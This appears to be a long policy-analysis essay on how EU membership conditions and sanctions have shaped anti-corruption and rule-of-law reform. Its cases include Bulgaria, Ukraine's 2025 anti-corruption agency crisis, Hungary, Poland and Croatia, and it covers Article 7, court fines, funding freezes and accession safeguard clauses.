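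Campos also reports an estimate of how much EU membership raised incomes. He and two colleagues compared each of the eight post-communist countries that joined in 2004 with a weighted mix of other countries whose economies had resembled its own before accession. They estimated that average incomes over the first ten years would have been about 15 percent lower outside the EU, with estimates ranging from 31 percent for Latvia to 0.3 percent for Slovakia. These figures combine the effect of better institutions with those of trade, investment and EU money, so they are better evidence of the size of the reward than of how well it anchored reform.

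### Poland, Bulgaria and the use of a date

If both the promise and the threat matter, telling a candidate when it will join is risky. Global Anticorruption Blog's *When Did EU Anticorruption Conditionality Work, and When Did It Fail?* makes this argument by contrasting Poland with Bulgaria. The EU refused to give Poland an accession date until the country had passed meaningful reforms. Between 2001 and 2004, Leszek Miller's government overhauled public procurement, broadened the criminal law on corruption between private firms and adopted an anti-corruption strategy. Poland signed its accession treaty in 2003 and joined the next year.

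Bulgaria's treaty set 2007 as the year of entry and left many reforms for later. The EU could postpone entry, but doing so became politically difficult once Bulgarians had a date to look forward to. In late 2006 EU experts still described Bulgaria's reform efforts as "a total mess". The prime minister warned that Bulgarians would take a delay as a rejection, and the EU admitted the country on time, with monitoring to continue after entry. In 2009 Transparency International found hardly any concrete, irreversible measures against corruption.

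The contrast is less clear-cut than the blog suggests. According to Campos, the EU had settled by late 2001 on ten countries joining in 2004, so Miller's government had a good idea of the date for most of its term. He agrees that doubt over who would join, and when, had given the EU leverage before then. The EU also had other reasons to let Bulgaria in, including instability in Kosovo and fear of Russian influence, according to research cited in *Reform Without Transformation*. Bulgaria might have entered in 2007 even without an early date, because leaving it out looked dangerous.

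Ukraine's bid raises the same problem. In February 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that his country "needs a date" for joining and aimed to be ready by 2027 (Bonomi 2026, *Why Credible EU Membership Matters*). A date would make the promise of membership more believable to Ukrainians, but it could also make a refusal by the EU harder to imagine.

### Ukraine's nine days in July 2025

Ukraine's National Anti-Corruption Bureau (NABU) investigates senior officials, and the Specialised Anti-Corruption Prosecutor's Office (SAPO) takes its cases to court. The EU had made independent bodies like these a core requirement for closer ties. On 22 July 2025, deputies unexpectedly added amendments about the two agencies to a bill on people missing near the front. Parliament passed the bill with 263 votes and Zelensky signed it, all on the same day. According to Human Rights Watch's *Ukraine* (2025),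 the prosecutor general, whom critics regarded as dependent on the president, could now take cases away from NABU, give orders to SAPO's prosecutors, and alone charge high-ranking officials.

Thousands of people, many of them teenagers and young adults, demonstrated in Kyiv, Lviv, Odesa and other cities on 22 and 23 July. These were the first widespread protests against the government since Russia's full-scale invasion.

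Before the signing, the EU's enlargement commissioner, Marta Kos, had warned Ukraine's deputy prime minister that the law broke commitments made in preparation for membership talks and would have serious consequences for the talks. The threat was weak by itself because Hungary was already blocking them. European Pravda's *How Zelenskyy undermined Ukraine's path to EU membership and what happens next* (2025) reports that EU officials had secretly planned to get around the veto and open the first cluster on 18 July. They had postponed this before the vote, mainly because some member states were not ready. Officials in Kyiv were also used to the EU not carrying out its threats, since it needed Ukraine to keep fighting.

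Money was a more immediate concern, because foreign partners were paying for nearly all of Ukraine's non-military spending. The business newspaper Ekonomichna Pravda reported that EU representatives told the government on 24 July that they were suspending all financial aid (published in English as EMPR's *$60 Billion at Stake*). About €18 billion of EU money was still due that year. The newspaper estimated that Ukraine could lose over $60 billion from all donors for 2025 and 2026. The International Monetary Fund warned that it could hold back $4.8 billion.

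The EU never publicly confirmed the suspension, according to Ukrainian News' *EU did not confirm warning to Ukraine about stopping financial assistance*, and it may have lacked the legal means to stop payments under its main aid programme, the Ukraine Facility. It did cut one payment that week, from €4.5 billion to €3.05 billion, but this was because Ukraine had finished only 13 of the 16 reforms due for that instalment and had asked for a partial payment on 6 June. Ukraine could still recover the rest by completing the reforms within 12 months, according to Kyiv Independent's *EU cuts next Ukraine Facility aid tranche over delayed reforms*.

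Zelensky soon sent parliament a new bill, prepared in consultation with both agencies. On 29 July European Pravda's *EU warns Kyiv it will halt funding* (2025) reported that EU officials were preparing in case deputies restored only part of the agencies' independence. Two days later parliament passed the bill by 331 votes to none, and Zelensky signed it within hours. Parliament has 450 seats, so at least 144 deputies voted for both laws. The new law reversed most of the changes but kept a rule letting the authorities appoint some other prosecutors without open competition.

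The protests began two days before the reported message about aid, so the EU did not start the resistance. OSW's *Ukraine* (2025), an analysis from a Warsaw research centre, attributes the reversal to public pressure but says that the EU's response clearly spurred the government on. It also suggests that the protests emboldened the EU, and that much of the anger came from fear of losing the path to membership. If so, the EU's influence came from both the money it could withhold and the protesters' hopes of membership. It is unclear whether either would have been enough alone. Ukraine is also unusual because few governments depend on foreign donors to pay pensions and salaries.

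Ukraine was still not a reliable reformer after the quick reversal. In June 2026 it was again at risk of losing EU money over unfinished reforms, according to UNN's *Ukraine risks losing 680 million euros in EU aid*.

### Turkey, North Macedonia and Georgia

Turkey became an official candidate in 1999 and reformed quickly enough to begin negotiations in 2005. Its new governing party, the AKP, had its own reasons to cooperate, since EU demands helped it weaken the old secular establishment in the state. The prospect of entry then faded. The EU's negotiating framework called the talks "open-ended", and France and Austria said they would hold referendums on Turkish entry. Between 2005 and 2010, 55 to 59 percent of people polled across the EU opposed Turkey's entry, many of them even if Turkey met the conditions. Turkey refused to extend its customs union to Cyprus, and by 2017 about half the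 negotiating chapters were frozen, mostly because of Cypriot and French vetoes.

Turkish democracy deteriorated over the same period, and Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier regard Turkey as the clearest case of the EU losing influence because it lost credibility. But the AKP also needed the EU less once it had beaten its domestic rivals, and further reform would have limited its own power. Both changes happened at about the same time, so we cannot tell from the Turkish case which mattered more. In June 2018 the EU's governments declared that the talks had effectively come to a standstill.

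North Macedonia is better evidence about the promise of membership, because the obstacle to its accession had little to do with the reforms the EU had asked for. The Commission repeatedly recommended opening talks, but from 2009 Greece blocked them over the country's name. Reform slowed, and Nikola Gruevski's government increased its control over the state. A later government took the political risk of changing the name, and the EU still postponed deciding whether to open talks three times in 2018 and 2019. Talks formally began in 2022, but by late 2025 North Macedonia had not opened any negotiating chapters, because Bulgaria was now making demands about history and identity.

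Georgia's government was unwilling to accept the domestic political risks of meeting the EU's demands. The EU made the country a candidate in December 2023. The following spring the ruling party, Georgian Dream, passed a law requiring many organisations with foreign funding to register as serving foreign interests, despite EU warnings and huge protests. EU leaders said in June 2024 that this had in effect halted accession. That November, after a disputed election, the prime minister announced that Georgia would not seek to open negotiations before the end of 2028. People protested night after night, but the government, unlike Ukraine's in 2025, did not give way. It did not rely on EU money for its budget, and meeting the EU's demands would have strengthened the groups most likely to remove it from office.

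*The External Incentives Model Embedded* (Buscaneanu and Li, 2024), a study of five eastern neighbours including Georgia and Ukraine, distinguishes the political burden of adopting regulations from that of transforming a political system. Georgian Dream might have accepted many food-safety rules, but free courts and independent watchdogs threatened its hold on power, and a distant reward could hardly make up for that.

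### Laws that change little

A government that wants to keep negotiating without giving up control can also pass the laws the Commission asks for but still choose who applies them. *Reform Without Transformation* describes this practice in the Western Balkans, where ruling parties fill the administration with supporters, make jobs and contracts depend on loyalty, and sometimes write private interests into the law itself. A procurement law may meet EU standards while officials arrange for only one firm to bid. Across the region, 38 percent of public tenders attracted a single bid, including 51 percent in Serbia and 65 percent in Bosnia and Herzegovina.

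Even the leading candidates have this problem. Montenegro has opened every negotiable chapter, yet prosecutors indicted the head of its anti-corruption agency for abuse of office and corruption. Only 26 percent of its citizens rate the independence of the courts as good. The average score of the six Western Balkan countries on the World Bank's control of corruption index fell from −0.34 in 2014–16 to −0.39 in 2020–23, while the EU average was 0.95. The decline was small, but it happened while these countries were adopting large amounts of EU law.

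The study argues that the arrangement suits both sides. The EU gets stable governments that keep Russia and China at a distance, and local leaders get money and recognition without losing the networks that keep them in power. Russia's invasion of Ukraine made enlargement more urgent. This strengthened the promise of membership but made it harder to believe that the EU would reject a candidate.

Bonomi is more hopeful, arguing that reform revives when membership becomes believable again. Montenegro had provisionally closed 13 of 33 chapters by January 2026 after years of paralysis, and Albania opened all of its chapters in little more than a year. But governments can make much of this progress by passing laws, so it is poor evidence that they comply in practice and not just on paper. Convictions of senior ruling-party officials, or competitive tenders won by firms without connections, would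 be better evidence.

The Global Anticorruption Blog finds that the effects of EU pressure lasted longest where it had created an organisation with its own staff and powers. Latvia's anti-corruption bureau, set up at the EU's urging, kept producing results after entry despite politicians' resistance. Hungary passed broad anti-corruption reforms in 2003, but after it joined the EU, the body responsible for them shrank to a few civil servants in the justice ministry. Independent agencies also provoke opposition. Some of the Ukrainian deputies who voted to curb NABU, the country's anti-corruption bureau, were under investigation themselves.

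## Backsliding inside the EU and what the Union could do about it

A country that joins the EU has already received the reward for its reforms. The existing members lose their largest sanction, which was refusing it entry, and the treaties give them no way to expel it. Their other sanctions become riskier to use because the new member can now block decisions on foreign policy, taxation and the admission of further countries, which require every government's consent. Leaving is still unattractive, since a country that left would lose its market access and its transfers. Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary began leaving the International Criminal Court in 2025, but it never tried to leave the EU and broke the EU's rules while remaining a member.

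### The first years of membership

Mungiu-Pippidi (2007) wrote in *Is East-Central Europe Backsliding?* that the EU's influence had worn off the day after accession "like a short-term anesthetic", and that political parties had gone back to their usual ways. *Why no backsliding?* (Levitz and Pop-Eleches, 2010), the best-known early test of this claim, found little support for it.

The study covered 28 post-communist countries from 1990 to 2007 and measured yearly changes in each country's democracy and governance scores. It allowed for differences that predated the EU's involvement, such as urbanisation, religious heritage and time spent in the Soviet Union, and for the level each country had already reached. After entry, the new members still improved faster on political rights, elections, government effectiveness and control of corruption than post-communist countries with no prospect of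 joining. Their progress had slowed, however, which Levitz and Pop-Eleches called "coasting along". Only political stability seemed to have worsened, and the evidence for that was weak.

They suggested that other ties had partly replaced the membership incentive. Countries whose citizens travelled abroad more, or had more emigrants in Western Europe, made faster progress against corruption. A July 2008 survey of 1,200 Bulgarians may help explain why. People with more experience of the West thought officials were about as corrupt as other Bulgarians did, but they were less satisfied with what the government was doing about corruption. More EU aid went with better democracy scores and more effective government, but not with less corruption or a stronger rule of law.

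Levitz and Pop-Eleches's data stopped three years after the first eight post-communist countries joined, and they limited their conclusion to the period before the financial crisis. An average across ten countries can also hide a sharp decline in one or two. Kartal, whose data run five years longer, found clear backsliding on corruption.

### What Hungary and Poland changed

Orbán's party, Fidesz, won just over half the vote and two-thirds of the seats in April 2010, enough to rewrite the constitution alone. That summer it changed the rules for nominating Constitutional Court judges so that it no longer needed opposition support. In November, after the court had struck down a retroactive tax, parliament took away most of its power to review laws on taxes and the budget. In December parliament gave wide powers over broadcasters and the press to a new Media Council, whose members the governing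 majority had picked for nine-year terms. In 2011 it enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 judges to 15 and adopted a new constitution, the Fundamental Law.

From January 2012 Hungarian judges had to retire at 62 instead of 70, which removved many of the most senior. András Baka, the president of the Supreme Court and a critic of the changes, lost his post three and a half years early. Parliament elected the head of a new National Judicial Office, who gained wide control over appointing judges. A constitutional amendment in 2013 ended the legal force of the Constitutional Court's earlier rulings. In 2018 pro-government owners gave more than 400 media outlets to a single foundation. In December 2023 parliament set up a Sovereignty Protection Office to investigate people and organisations suspected of serving foreign interests.

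Poland's Law and Justice party (PiS) won an outright majority in October 2015 but not the two-thirds it needed to amend the constitution. It therefore targeted the Constitutional Tribunal, the court that interprets the constitution. The outgoing parliament had just elected five judges to the Tribunal, two of them to seats not yet vacant. In December PiS elected five judges of its own. President Andrzej Duda, an ally, swore in four of them overnight, hours before the Tribunal ruled that three of the earlier judges had been validly elected. The government later refused to publish some of the Tribunal's rulings.

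A law that Duda signed in January 2016 let the treasury minister appoint the heads of public television and radio. In March the justice minister also became prosecutor general. Laws passed in December 2017 let the lower house of parliament choose the 15 judges on the National Council of the Judiciary, which nominates all other judges. The same laws lowered the Supreme Court's retirement age from 70 to 65 and gave the court a Disciplinary Chamber that could punish judges anywhere in the country. From early 2020 judges could face discipline for questioning whether a colleague's appointment was lawful.

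Both governments could defend many of these steps individually, because other democracies also have retirement ages for judges and parliaments that help choose them. The damage came from the steps in combination, which was difficult for the EU to address because its lawyers mostly had to challenge one measure at a time.

### Article 7

The treaties do contain a procedure for judging a country's conduct as a whole. Under Article 7, a third of the member states, the European Parliament or the Commission can ask the Council to declare a clear risk of a serious breach of the Union's values. After hearing the country concerned, the Council can do so by a four-fifths majority, with Parliament's consent. If the other countries' heads of government then agree unanimously that a serious and persistent breach exists, the Council can suspend some of the country's rights, including its vote, by qualified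 majority.

The Commission began the procedure against Poland in December 2017, and Parliament began it against Hungary in September 2018. Orbán and Polish leaders each promised to veto sanctions on the other's country. Marović and Barbullushi (2026), in *Enforcement, Incentives, and the Missing Link*, conclude that the need for unanimity made sanctions unattainable and that the procedure did not change Hungary's behaviour.

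Unanimity only partly explains the outcome. The Council could have confirmed a clear risk with four-fifths of its members, but in both cases it held hearings and never voted on the question. According to bne IntelliNews' *Hungary nears exit from Article 7 procedure after Magyar-Metsola talks*, too few member states supported anything stronger. The Hungarian case has outlasted the Orbán government that caused it. The Council was still hearing a Hungarian delegation in June 2026, and Genovese (2026), in *MEPs on track to end article 7 'nuclear option' against Hungary*, reported that Parliament expected to make its final decision in early 2027.

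### Infringement cases and daily fines

The Commission can use the infringement procedure without relying on other governments. It sends the country a letter of formal notice, then a reasoned opinion setting out the breach, and then sues it in the EU's Court of Justice. If the country ignores the judgment, the Commission can go back and ask the court to fine it. The court can also order a country to suspend a measure before the final judgment, and fine it for each day it disobeys.

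For most of this period the Commission had to show that a particular measure broke a particular rule of EU law. For example, it challenged Hungary's early retirement of judges as age discrimination and won in November 2012, within a year of the lower retirement age taking effect. But the government had already filled many of the posts. Hungary complied with the judgment by raising the retirement age again and compensating the judges, but few of those who had led courts got their old positions back, so the government kept much of what it had gained from the breach.

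A faster order worked better in Poland. In October 2018, while the case was still pending, the EU's Court of Justice told Poland to stop forcing Supreme Court judges into early retirement, and parliament reinstated them within weeks.

Other rulings came years too late. The independent station Klubrádió lost its Budapest frequency in February 2021, and the court did not rule against Hungary until February 2026, according to the chronology in *Hungary* (Wahl, 2026). On 21 April 2026, nine days after Orbán lost an election, the court ruled against a 2021 Hungarian law restricting what minors could see about homosexuality and transgender people. That judgment was the first to find that a country had violated the values in Article 2 of the EU treaty. It lets the Commission challenge a set of related provisions as a whole, but only for breaches that are "manifest and particularly serious".

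The fines have been large by the court's standards. In July 2021 the court ordered Poland to suspend the Disciplinary Chamber's work. Poland did not fully obey, and in October the court imposed a fine of €1 million a day. It halved the rate in April 2023 after Poland made some changes. The fines ended in June 2023 and totalled about €550 million. Poland would not pay, so the Commission deducted the money from its EU transfers.

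In June 2024 the court fined Hungary €200 million, plus €1 million a day, for ignoring an earlier judgment on asylum. Hungary owed €353 million by that November, according to Political Capital's *Proceedings against Hungary continue as Schengen deal nears for Bulgaria and Romania*. *Hungary after Orbán?* (Maurice, 2026) reports that Hungary was still incurring the daily penalty in April 2026.

A government can accept fines of this size if the measure being punished helps keep it in power. A fine of a million euros a day comes to €365 million a year. When its fines began, Poland was also waiting for about €35 billion in EU recovery grants and loans, nearly a hundred times as much.

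### The Repubblika ruling

The Copenhagen criteria set conditions for joining the EU but included no provision for members that later stopped meeting them. The Court of Justice partly closed this gap in April 2021, in a case from Malta in which Repubblika, a civic group, argued that the prime minister had too much power over appointing judges.

The court reasoned that a country freely commits itself to the Union's values when it joins the EU, and that respecting those values is a condition of the rights of membership. A member state therefore cannot change its laws in ways that weaken protection of the rule of law or make its judges less independent. Malta won because it had created a committee in 2016 to vet candidates for judgeships, which gave its judges more protection than they had when the country joined in 2004.

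The ruling works like a non-regression clause, which forbids a state from lowering its protection below the level it has already reached, although no government ever negotiated or signed such a clause. In July 2021 the court applied the ruling to Poland's disciplinary system for judges. The principle is attractive to reformers because it makes each improvement harder to undo.

The principle also has weaknesses. The level of protection a country has reached is easier to identify for a rule about appointments than for how officials behave. The principle preserves less in a country that joined with poor protection, unless the court also applies a common minimum. A reformer might hesitate to try out a stronger rule that a successor could not relax. The Commission also enforces the principle through the same slow cases and fines. In October 2021 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, by then controlled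 by PiS appointees, ruled that parts of the EU treaties conflicted with the Polish constitution.

### Withholding money

EU leaders agreed in late 2020 to link payments from the Union to respect for the rule of law (Carnegie Endowment, 2021). Hungary and Poland had blocked the EU's seven-year budget to prevent the link. They gave way when the other leaders promised that the Commission would not use the new regulation until the Court of Justice had ruled on it. The court upheld it in February 2022. The Commission opened a case against Hungary in April, just after Orbán won his fourth election in a row.

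The regulation requires the Commission to show that a breach of the rule of law harms the EU's budget, or seriously risks harming it, in a sufficiently direct way. The Commission notifies the country, considers its reply and any remedies it offers, and proposes measures to the Council. The Council decides by qualified majority, so a single ally of the accused government cannot block the measures. Because the breach must affect the budget, the regulation covers rigged public contracts and timid prosecutors but mostly not a captured broadcaster or an unfair electoral law.

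In September 2022 the Commission proposed suspending €7.5 billion in EU funds for Hungary, and it kept that figure in November, according to Budapest Business Journal's *EC Clears Hungary RRF Plan but Links Payouts to 'Super Milestones'*. In December the Council suspended about €6.3 billion, 55 percent of the commitments under three regional development (cohesion) programmes. It also stopped new EU commitments to Hungary's public interest trusts, the foundations that ran most of the country's universities, many of which had politicians on their boards. That month Hungary lifted its vetoes on €18 billion in aid for Ukraine and on a minimum corporate tax.

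The EU also held back Hungary's share of the Recovery and Resilience Facility, a fund set up after the Covid-19 pandemic that pays countries for completing agreed reforms and investments. The European Commission's *Commission finds that Hungary has not progressed enough in its reforms* (2022) explains that Hungary had promised 17 measures to protect the EU's money. The Commission combined these with court reforms into 27 "super milestones", all of which Hungary had to complete before it could receive any regular payment. By 2026 the money at stake was €10.4 billion, including €6.5 billion in grants.

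A separate set of conditions, based on the EU's charter of fundamental rights, blocked most of the remaining cohesion funds. On these the Hungarian government did act, passing a reform in 2023 that strengthened the National Judicial Council, which judges elect. That December the Commission released €10.2 billion. It announced the decision the day before a summit on Ukraine at which Hungary had threatened to use its veto, according to Portfolio's *European Commission unblocks €10.2 billion of cohesion funds for Hungary* (2023). At the summit Orbán left the room while the other leaders agreed to open membership talks with Ukraine. The European Parliament later sued the Commission over the release.

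The Commission had also approved a €920 million advance from the recovery fund in November 2023, without conditions according to Euronews (2023). About €21 billion was still locked after the December release, according to the Commission statement that IEU Monitoring republished.

Reform then more or less stopped. Hungary offered a new law on the trusts in December 2024, but the Commission found that it did not deal with the conflicts of interest on their boards (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission considers that Hungary has not sufficiently addressed breaches*). In November 2025 four Hungarian civic groups judged that the Integrity Authority, an anti-corruption body set up in 2022 to satisfy the EU, had only partly met its milestone. Problems remained with its powers and with the checking of officials' asset declarations, according to a table published by the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025).

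### Why the EU acted so late

Fidesz had governed for twelve years before the EU withheld any money from Hungary over the rule of law. The political scientist R. Daniel Kelemen argues that the Union had meanwhile helped to keep Orbán in power, a situation he calls an authoritarian equilibrium. In an interview on the UCL Europe Blog, *Curing the virus of autocracy in Europe* (2020), he describes how party politics protected Orbán. Fidesz belonged to the European People's Party (EPP), the centre-right alliance that included Angela Merkel's Christian Democrats, and strengthened it with its seats in the European Parliament. EU funds also gave the government money to reward its supporters, as oil revenue does in a dictatorship. Kelemen's wider argument is that free movement helped too, because it lets discontented citizens emigrate when they might otherwise have stayed and voted for the opposition.

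The EU's treatment of Poland and Hungary fits the point about parties fairly well. PiS was never in the EPP, and the Commission started Article 7 proceedings against Poland about two years after PiS took office. The Commission never did so against Hungary, where the European Parliament started the proceedings after eight years of Fidesz government. Fidesz left the EPP in March 2021, and the Commission moved against Hungary's EU funds the following year. But the split from the EPP was one of several changes. The conditionality regulation only became usable in 2022, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made Hungary's vetoes much more irritating to its partners.

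The claim about emigration is less certain, because emigrants can vote and some go home with higher expectations. Levitz and Pop-Eleches cite an estimate that about 80 percent of Polish voters in Britain opposed the PiS-led coalition in 2007, when it lost power.

Anna Meyerrose places the EU's responsibility earlier, in the process of joining. She found that new democracies were more likely to backslide if they belonged to the international organisations usually credited with promoting democracy. She argues that these organisations strengthen the executive over parliament because they deal mainly with ministers and officials, and that they settle many economic questions in advance, so parties have less to compete over and some turn to national identity. In *Five Questions on the State of Democracy in Europe*, Meyerrose (2024) discusses how this applies to the EU and compares Hungary and Poland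 with Spain and Portugal. Spain and Portugal joined in 1986, when the EU's demands were much lighter, and their institutions did not decline in the same way.

This argument does not easily account for the other countries that joined in 2004. Estonia and Slovenia adopted the same body of EU law as Hungary and relied on ministers and officials in the same way, but their governments did not take over the courts. The accession process may have weakened parliaments everywhere, but what happened in Hungary also required a party with a large majority and the will to use it.

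Kelemen's argument has also drawn replies. Blauberger and Sedelmeier (2024) think EU leaders have considerable room to choose how to respond to backsliding, and deny that structural conditions determine the response. Hanelt (2024), in *Supranational Tug of War*, traced the EU's actions towards both countries up to the end of 2021 and found many of them slow and ineffective, but also saw the Union moving towards more serious consequences for such governments. Kelemen himself accepts that the EU became tougher from 2022, and in *Will the EU Escape Its Autocracy Trap?* he asks whether this change, together with the Polish opposition's victory in 2023, would be enough to break the pattern.

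### Poland's early release

PiS lost its majority in October 2023, and Donald Tusk, whose party belongs to the EPP, became prime minister. In 2024 the Commission unblocked €137 billion in EU funds and closed the Article 7 procedure. It relied on an action plan from the new government and on some measures that PiS had already taken.

The plan needed the cooperation of people whom PiS had put in place. Tusk lacked the two-thirds majority needed to amend the constitution, and Duda could veto ordinary laws. Duda's successor, the PiS-backed Karol Nawrocki, continued to obstruct the reforms. Maurice reports that in April 2026 the Constitutional Tribunal and a disputed chamber of the Supreme Court remained unreformed, although the Court of Justice had ruled in 2025 that neither was an independent court. About a third of serving Polish judges, and 60 percent of those on the Supreme Court, had gained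 their posts through the National Council of the Judiciary after PiS changed how its members were chosen.

Maurice argues that the EU gave up its influence by releasing all the money at once. It could legally freeze the funds again, but that would punish a pro-reform government for the president's vetoes. Critics also saw party loyalty in the decision, since Commission President Ursula von der Leyen belongs to the EPP and had signalled before the election that she meant to release the funds.

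### Hungary after the April 2026 election

On 12 April 2026 the Tisza party, led by the former Fidesz member Péter Magyar, won 141 of the 199 seats in Hungary's parliament, on a turnout of 79 percent. Unlike Tusk, Magyar had enough seats to change the constitution. About €18 billion in EU funds was blocked when he won, and he had very little time to secure the recovery money, because Hungary had to meet its milestones by 31 August to claim any of it.

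Magyar took office on 9 May, and on 29 May he and von der Leyen agreed that Hungary could have about €10 billion in recovery money and €6.4 billion in cohesion funds if it carried out the necessary reforms. Parliament amended the Fundamental Law on 13 July. According to Wahl, the amendment restored the Constitutional Court's full jurisdiction, limited members of parliament to three terms and created an authority to recover stolen state assets. It also ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok and reintroduced an age limit of 70 for Constitutional Court judges, which removed four of them. In August parliament elected András Baka (Wahl spells the name Barka) as president. Baka is the judge who lost the top post at the Supreme Court in 2012.

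Fidesz had used age limits and shortened terms for the opposite purpose, and a future two-thirds majority could use them again. The amendment also reduced the number of laws that need a two-thirds vote in parliament to change. That helps Magyar dismantle what Fidesz left behind, but it makes his own reforms easier to repeal. Hungary's entry into the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which Orbán had always refused to join, is better protected against a successor. The Office is an EU body, independent of national governments, that prosecutes fraud against the Union's budget.

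At the end of August a minister announced that Hungary had met every milestone and adopted more than 100 pieces of legislation, as Xinhua's *Hungary meets conditions to unlock 10 bln euros in EU recovery funds* (2026) reports. On 23 September the Commission proposed lifting the December 2022 measures. It cited changes to public procurement, conflict-of-interest rules, prosecution and the Integrity Authority's powers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU considers restoring €4.2b funding as Hungary claims rule of law progress* (2026).

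The Council agreed on 13 October, freeing €4.2 billion and reopening EU research and student-exchange programmes to the universities that the measures had shut out (Xinhua, *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds*, 2026). The original suspension had covered about €6.3 billion. Cohesion money expires if a country does not use it in time, and Hungary had lost about €1 billion this way at the end of 2024 and again in 2025, which roughly accounts for the difference.

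The Commission then partly approved Hungary's request for €10 billion in recovery money on 20 November, finding that Hungary had met 126 of 127 milestones and targets. The exception was an interim report on how well certain tax rules worked, according to The Brussels Times' *Hungary’s €10b EU recovery request partly stalls over missed benchmark* (2026). Hungary had two months to respond, and the Commission could reduce the payment if it still judged the milestone unmet. There were also fewer milestones and targets to meet than in April, when the plan contained 368.

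A few months was too short to see how officials would apply the new laws. In its July report on the rule of law, the Commission still criticised the low number of prosecutions and final judgments in high-level corruption cases. The law professors John Morijn and Kim Lane Scheppele had warned in May, with Poland in mind, that the EU should pay only for laws that were "actually being applied".

### Did the money change anything?

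Marović and Barbullushi argue that EU pressure on Hungary worked only once it affected access to funds. Article 7 proceedings had produced nothing since 2018, but freezing funds led Hungary to create the Integrity Authority and, in 2023, to reform its judiciary. Similarly, eight months of daily fines had not made Poland abolish its Disciplinary Chamber, but it did so in July 2022, when EU recovery money also depended on it. The PiS government replaced the chamber with another whose independence critics also doubted.

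Some of these changes mattered even under Orbán. To obtain EU money, his government gave Hungary's National Judicial Council new powers in 2023. The European Commission (2026) reports that the council went on using those powers, and that in January 2026 it publicly defended judges who had come under undue pressure.

The other reading is that voters brought about the change in Hungary and the EU rewarded it with money afterwards. Orbán left the super milestones incomplete for more than three years, at a cost of billions, whereas Magyar's government reported completing them less than four months after taking office. Orbán accepted limited reforms but none that threatened his control of the state, and Marović and Barbullushi agree that most of his concessions were narrow. They also think the money came too late to undo a state capture that was already complete.

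The two readings overlap, because the frozen funds also gave the opposition something to campaign on, as the prospect of membership had in the 1990s. Magyar promised higher spending on public services and, Maurice notes, presented restoring the rule of law partly as a way to get the EU's money back. But Hungarians were also voting on corruption, wages and sixteen years of government by the same party, and nobody has shown how many votes the freeze changed.

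Poland helps test both explanations. Its voters also removed a backsliding government while the EU was withholding funds, and the new government also wanted to restore the courts. The EU released the money before Poland had passed the laws, and Tusk's government then could not pass them because it lacked the votes to override a presidential veto. Hungary's new government had a large enough majority to pass its laws, and it received the money afterwards. The EU's stricter timing may have helped in Hungary, but it would not have given Tusk the votes he needed.

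## Accession treaties that allow sanctions after entry

Hungary had belonged to the EU for sixteen years before EU leaders agreed on a way to withhold money over the rule of law. They could have written such a penalty into Hungary's accession treaty. A candidate has strong reasons to accept conditions before entry, but once it is a member, the other members cannot add to the treaties without its consent. Accession treaties since 2003 have contained safeguard clauses, but these were narrow and soon expired. In 2026 the EU's governments began negotiating much stronger ones for Montenegro.

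### The three-year clauses

*Towards a New Generation of Safeguard Clauses* (Subotić, 2026), written for the Belgrade think tank CEP, compares the accession treaties of 2003, 2005 and 2011. Each treaty contained two clauses that the European Commission could use against a new member that broke its promises. One protected the internal market, the area in which goods, services, money and workers move freely between members. The other covered cooperation on justice, such as recognising each other's court judgments.

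The Commission could act if a failure was causing, or was about to cause, serious harm in either area. It could act on its own initiative or at a member state's request, without needing a vote by the other governments. It had to impose any measure within three years of the country's entry, but the measure could then last until the country had fixed the problem. The treaties said little about what the measures would be, and Subotić argues that this weakened the threat.

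Subotić describes two cases in which the Commission used the clauses successfully. In one, in December 2006, days before Bulgaria joined, the Commission judged the country's air-safety controls inadequate and denied Bulgarian airlines the rights of EU carriers. Inspectors later found a marked improvement, and the Commission lifted the measure in September 2008.

The other case concerned Croatia, which changed its extradition law three days before it joined in July 2013. The new version let it refuse to surrender people wanted elsewhere in the EU for crimes committed before 7 August 2002. That September the Commission invoked the justice clause and moved to freeze €120 million meant to prepare Croatia for the Schengen area, whose members don't normally check passports at their shared borders. A week later Croatia agreed to bring its law into line with EU rules by 1 January 2014.

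Both problems were easy to define and check, and neither government had to weaken its hold on power to fix them. The gain from a breach, B in the earlier calculation, was small, so a modest penalty was enough.

### Bulgaria and Romania after 2007

Bulgaria and Romania also joined with weak courts and widespread corruption, which were much harder to fix. On 13 December 2006 the Commission used the two safeguard clauses as the legal basis for a Cooperation and Verification Mechanism (CVM). Under it, the Commission set both countries benchmarks on judicial reform and corruption, set Bulgaria benchmarks on organised crime as well, and reported on their progress. If either country fell short, the Commission could let other members stop recognising its court judgments and arrest warrants. Vachudova and Aneta Spendzharova called the available measures "relatively inconsequential" in a 2012 study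 cited by Subotić. The measures would also have been awkward to use, because a suspect wanted in Sofia could have avoided arrest by moving to a member state that no longer recognised Bulgarian warrants.

The Commission could invoke the clauses only until the end of 2009, but the CVM ran until September 2023, so for most of that time the pressure had to come from elsewhere. Marović and Barbullushi conclude that the mechanism had real influence only when it affected something else the two countries wanted. One example was EU money, which was suspended in 2008 and 2009. Another was entry to Schengen, which France and Germany said in a joint letter in December 2010 should wait until both countries had made more progress. The Commission repeatedly denied any formal connection between Schengen and the benchmarks, but the governments that had to approve the two countries' entry could still link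 them.

Romania and Bulgaria responded differently to the CVM. In Romania it helped strengthen anti-corruption institutions where politicians already had some will to strengthen them. Bulgaria formally complied with benchmarks while still failing to curb high-level corruption. Since both joined on the same day and faced much the same monitoring, the difference probably came from domestic politics. We can't tell from this comparison how either country would have done without the CVM.

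Using Schengen entry as a reward also left the two countries unsure whether meeting the benchmarks would be enough, because no treaty specified which reforms would earn entry. Subotić would prefer to put stronger sanctions in the accession treaty rather than use Schengen entry as a reward.

### Croatia's monitoring before entry

After the CVM's mixed results, the EU tried to get more reform from Croatia before it joined. Article 36 of Croatia's act of accession applied from the signing of the treaty in December 2011 until accession in July 2013. The Commission issued progress reports and could send expert missions and warning letters. If it found serious problems, the Council could take "all appropriate measures" by qualified majority, which normally means 55 percent of member states representing 65 percent of the EU's population. Marović and Barbullushi say these measures could include postponing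 Croatia's entry.

In October 2012 the Commission listed eight chapters in which Croatia had to do more, including competition, the courts and border management. Governments in Britain, the Netherlands and Germany studied the Commission's reports before their countries ratified the treaty. By the last report, in spring 2013, Croatia had completed ten priority actions. Marović and Barbullushi credit the threat of delay with late reforms to judicial cooperation and anti-corruption oversight. However, any member state could also have refused to ratify, so Article 36 was only one reason for Croatia to hurry.

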